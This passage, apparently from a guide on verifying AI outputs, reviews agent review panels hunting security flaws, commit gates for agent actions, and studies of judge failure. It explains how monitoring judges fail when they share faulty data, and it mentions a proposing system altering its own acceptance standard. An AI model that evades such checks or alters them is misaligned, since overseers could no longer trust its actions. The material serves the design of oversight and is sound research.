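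The process rejected about 135 of about 171 candidates, or 79%. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates, and stage B removed about 42% of the rest. These figures are one person's estimates, made afterward, and they don't add up exactly, partly because some campaigns added candidates along the way. Two later campaigns, which followed the finished method, rejected 83% of 30 candidates.

Agarwal made the test in stage C compulsory because of the OpenSSL case. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker send altered copies of an encrypted message and learn something secret from differences in the software's responses. The reviewers assumed that any message with valid padding would yield the real key, but only the original does. An altered message with valid padding yields a wrong key, which then fails a later check in the same way as a message with invalid padding.

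An agent that had not seen the discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have had no difference to observe. Agarwal writes in places that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but that is the number who worked on the campaign. The detailed account describes ten dedicated reviewers who confirmed it. If each of the ten had an independent 30% chance of accepting a false claim, all ten would accept it only about six times in a million.

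A test can also mislead. In a campaign on another library, wolfSSL, one test appeared to confirm a leak but had detected the result of its own calculation. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour.

The reviewer from another model family contributed less often. Across all the campaigns, it removed about five candidates that had survived earlier stages. In the campaign on libfuse, a file-system library, it found faults in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude models had approved (16%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 40%), and three bugs that those models had missed. These finds were valuable, but the reviewer also approached the code afresh and with little background, so the difference in family may not fully explain them.

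The process also rejected at least one real flaw. In lcms2, a colour-management library, the agents unanimously dismissed a bug because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. After a person overruled them, an agent assigned to find a smaller trigger got it down to 4.8 KB, and the bug received an official vulnerability number.

Nobody knows how many other real flaws were among the 135 rejections, so the 79% rejection rate doesn't measure how often the process was right. Agarwal ran the search alone, with expert knowledge, and changed the method along the way. There was also no ablation, a comparison that removes one stage at a time, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed. The OpenSSL case is still good evidence that a test can settle a question that a panel got wrong, because we know what the mistake was and why it happened.

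### Different judges, same faulty data

Two judges can also share an error because they read the same faulty data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, studied this problem in commit gates, the last checks before an AI agent's proposed changes to databases, access rights and similar systems take effect. In one scenario, someone has revoked the approval for a database change, but the agent and the first judge both read copies that still show it. However many judges are added, they could all approve the change if they read those same copies.

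The experiment used 2,880 simulated scenarios, most with some fault in the data. Two judges had to approve each proposal. The first always read data from the same source as the agent, and the second varied. The table shows the share of unsafe proposals that both approved.

| Second judge | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

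Changing the source reduced false acceptances by about 41 points, and changing the model reduced them by about 11. The contrast is even larger in the single judges' error rates. The first model, Qwen3-4B, had a J of about 13 points with the agent's source and 36 with the independent one, while the second, Phi-4-mini, had a J of only 5 and 12. Phi-4-mini approved fewer unsafe proposals mainly because it approved fewer proposals overall, including just 37% of safe ones when it read the independent source, so most of the apparent benefit of changing the model was probably extra strictness.

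The first judge also added little once the second had good data. With data from the independent source, Phi-4-mini alone approved 25.4% of unsafe proposals, compared with 22.9% for the pair. Replacing a check that reads bad data with one that reads good data can work nearly as well as using both, and it costs less.

An independent source helps only if it is sound and the judge can use it. When every source was out of date, the best pair still approved 41% of unsafe proposals. In a separate test with questions about financial tables, Phi-4-mini rejected every answer, and Qwen3-4B approved slightly more unsafe answers with the correct table (20%) than with the corrupted one (17%). These were small models running on one laptop, so stronger judges might benefit more. Zheng and colleagues chose how often each source failed, so the size of the effect won't carry over directly to a real system.

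A check can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. In tests on a real database, another program sometimes changed the data between the last check and the agent's action. Every method that relied only on judges then allowed the same 12 unsafe changes in 36 trials. A check inside the database transaction, which tests every condition at the moment of the change, allowed no unsafe changes in 216 trials and let the agent complete 81% of its tasks. Such a check is better than any panel of judges if software can express all the conditions.

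### Nine methods with similar results

One study seems to show that the choice of method hardly matters. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) compared nine ways of checking answers by Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to 300 problems in areas such as maths, logic, finance and programming. The methods included asking the model to review its answer, running code, applying fixed rules, asking a different model, and combinations of these. The reported "false-positive rate" was between 76% and 98% for every method. Huang concludes that the difficulty lies in asking a model to verify free text, whatever the mechanism.

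The denominator of the percentages is unclear. The paper's summary describes how often the models accept a wrong answer, which would be the false acceptance rate, but the appendix describes a share of problems. The percentages could also be the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In that case they would mostly reflect how poor the answers were, because the models scored only about 17% to 22% on these problems, and a verifier that accepted everything would get around 80%.

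The scoring makes the figure even harder to interpret. Any answer below full marks counted as wrong. Answers to the 50 programming problems got credit only if they were formatted as code patches, but the models wrote prose, so accepting any of those answers counted as an error. The study also doesn't report false rejection rates for the nine methods.

The most puzzling result comes from the "ground-truth oracle" method, in which the verifier could see the correct answer. Its rate was 87% for both models. In the experiments on reference answers, access to the answer usually made judges much more accurate, and a verifier that simply compared each answer with the correct one should have rejected nearly every wrong answer. Huang doesn't explain this. Either the verifier made little use of the correct answer, or the percentage measures something other than false acceptance. Until we know which,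 the study is weak evidence that the methods are equally bad.

Both main models also date from 2024, and the only judge from another family was GPT-4o mini. Huang takes that judge's high rate as ruling out shared errors, but a small judge may be inaccurate for other reasons, and models from different developers also share errors.

Another part of the study supports execution more clearly. When the system had a model write Python code for the maths and finance problems and then ran it, the two models' average score rose from 18.7% to 28.0%. The code solved the problems instead of checking the answers. Using code also made errors more repeatable. Of the problems this system got wrong, 31% with Llama and 25% with Qwen had the same wrong answer in all three runs, compared with about 21% for ordinary answers.

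### Giving better verifiers more weight

When verifiers differ a lot in quality, giving their votes equal weight loses information from the better ones. In the running example, an acceptance triples the odds that an output is correct, and a rejection divides them by seven. Suppose three weaker judges each accept 60% of wrong outputs and reject 30% of correct ones. A rejection from one of them lowers the odds by only a quarter (0.3/0.4 = 0.75).

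If the good judge accepts an output and all three weak ones reject it, a majority vote rejects it. But if the judges' errors are independent, the four verdicts together slightly raise the odds that the output is correct, by a factor of 3 × 0.75³ ≈ 1.27.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver on this principle. It combines 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). Weaver turns each score into a yes or no, drops the least useful verifiers and estimates the error rates of the rest, mostly from how often pairs of them agree. As a result, only about 1% of the data has to be labeled.

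In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and Weaver picked one answer. The figures are averages over four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions.

| How the system chose an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The first answer | 68.4% |
| The most common answer | 72.2% |
| Equal average of ten reward models that rank highest on a public benchmark | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
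| Always a correct answer if there is one | 91.9% |

The ten top-ranked reward models did barely better than taking the first answer, which is another reason to test verifiers on the task itself. Weighting accounts for only part of the gap between them and Weaver, because Weaver also used more verifiers and could drop some of them. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared Weaver with an equal average of the same verifiers, Weaver scored 2 to 10 points higher.

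Weighting had helped very little on Kohli's panel of nine judges. It had more room to help in Weaver, whose verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Weaver's task was also easier, because it only has to pick the best of 100 answers, and it picks one even when all are wrong. A verifier that scores every answer to a question too high can still rank the right one first, but it will accept too many wrong answers if it has to judge each one alone.

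Weaver's method assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether the answer is correct. Verifiers that share a mistake will agree more often, so Weaver may overestimate their accuracy and give them too much weight. Someone with enough labelled outputs can avoid this by measuring the combination's two error rates directly.

### Choosing the checks and their order

The following procedure starts with the evidence that is hardest to argue with and adds judges only where they are needed.

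1. Estimate the harm of accepting a wrong output, the cost of rejecting a correct one and the cost of a person's review. Without these figures there is no way to say how strict the checks should be.
2. List the requirements that software can decide, such as whether the code compiles or a summary is short enough. Reject an output that fails any of them, once known-correct outputs have shown that the checks are not too strict.
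3. For claims about behaviour, run a test. For questions with a settled answer, use a reference. For claims about the state of the world, read a source that doesn't depend on the data the system used. If the output is an action, repeat this check at the moment the action takes effect.
4. Give what remains to the judge that did best on labelled outputs, with the evidence in front of it. Use a short list of critical yes/no checks if the standard would otherwise be vague, and ask for evidence of each fault so that a program or a second judge can test it.
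5. Add another judge only if the labelled set shows that it catches wrong outputs the first one accepts, and count the extra false rejections it causes.

For minor decisions, the procedure can stop as soon as the remaining errors are too minor to justify the next check. A suggestion that a person will read anyway may need only the second step, while an automatic payment may need all five.

If two checks in a series are equally necessary, the order affects only their cost, as long as neither sees the other's verdict. Suppose they cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ and reject shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of all outputs. Running the first one first costs $c_1 + (1-f_1)c_2$ on average, so it should go first if

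$$\frac{c_1}{f_1} < \frac{c_2}{f_2}.$$

The judge in the running example rejects 28% of outputs. If the judge costs 2 cents per output, and a test costs 10 cents and rejects 25%, running the judge first costs an average of 9.2 cents per output, while running the test first costs 11.5 cents.

That saving isn't worthwhile if the test is much more reliable than the judge on the same point. With the two in series, the judge would wrongly reject correct outputs that the test would have passed. It is better to let the test decide that point and use the judge for what the test doesn't cover.

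The system should also record what each check established. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), an essay on AI-assisted chip design, separates evidence that applies to the current version from evidence that was once sound but is now out of date. If the output changes after a check, every check that depended on the changed part has to run again. Wang also argues that the system proposing a change must not be able to alter the standard for accepting it.

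### When to send a case to a person

Suppose an output still has a probability $w$ of being wrong after all the automated checks. If accepting a wrong output costs $L$ and rejecting a correct one costs $K$, then accepting this output costs $wL$ on average and rejecting it costs $(1-w)K$. A person's review is worthwhile when it costs less than both.

For example, suppose $L$ is $500, $K$ is $50 and a review costs $20. The table applies these figures to the running example's judge and to both systems it checked in the first section.

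| Output | Share wrong | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of rejecting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% correct system, judge accepts | 12.5% | $62.50 | $43.75 | Ask a person |
| 70% correct system, judge rejects | 75% | $375 | $12.50 | Reject |
| 95% correct system, judge accepts | 1.7% | $8.60 | $49.10 | Accept |
| 95% correct system, judge rejects | 27% | $135 | $36.50 | Ask a person |

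A person should review the outputs the judge accepts from the weaker system. The same judge's acceptances can stand for the better system, and the person should review its rejections instead. If the system improves but the review process stays the same, people will be reviewing the wrong outputs.

This calculation assumes that the person is always right, as Zheng and colleagues also assume in their experiment. A careless or overworked reviewer helps less. Human review can also use up most of the saving from automation. Among the automated policies in their main results that completed a useful share of tasks, the safest made unsafe changes in 0.8% of scenarios but sent 56% to a person.

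When judges disagree, it makes sense to ask a person to decide. In the running example, two independent judges would disagree on 252 of the 1,000 outputs, and half of those 252 would be wrong. After a person had settled the disagreements, only 27 wrong outputs would pass and only 7 correct ones would fail.

With a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer would have only 126 conflicts to settle, but both judges would accept about 58 wrong outputs and reject about 38 correct ones. A person should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, including rejections like the one in lcms2. Here, a sample of 50 joint acceptances would contain four or five wrong outputs on average, which is enough to reveal the problem.
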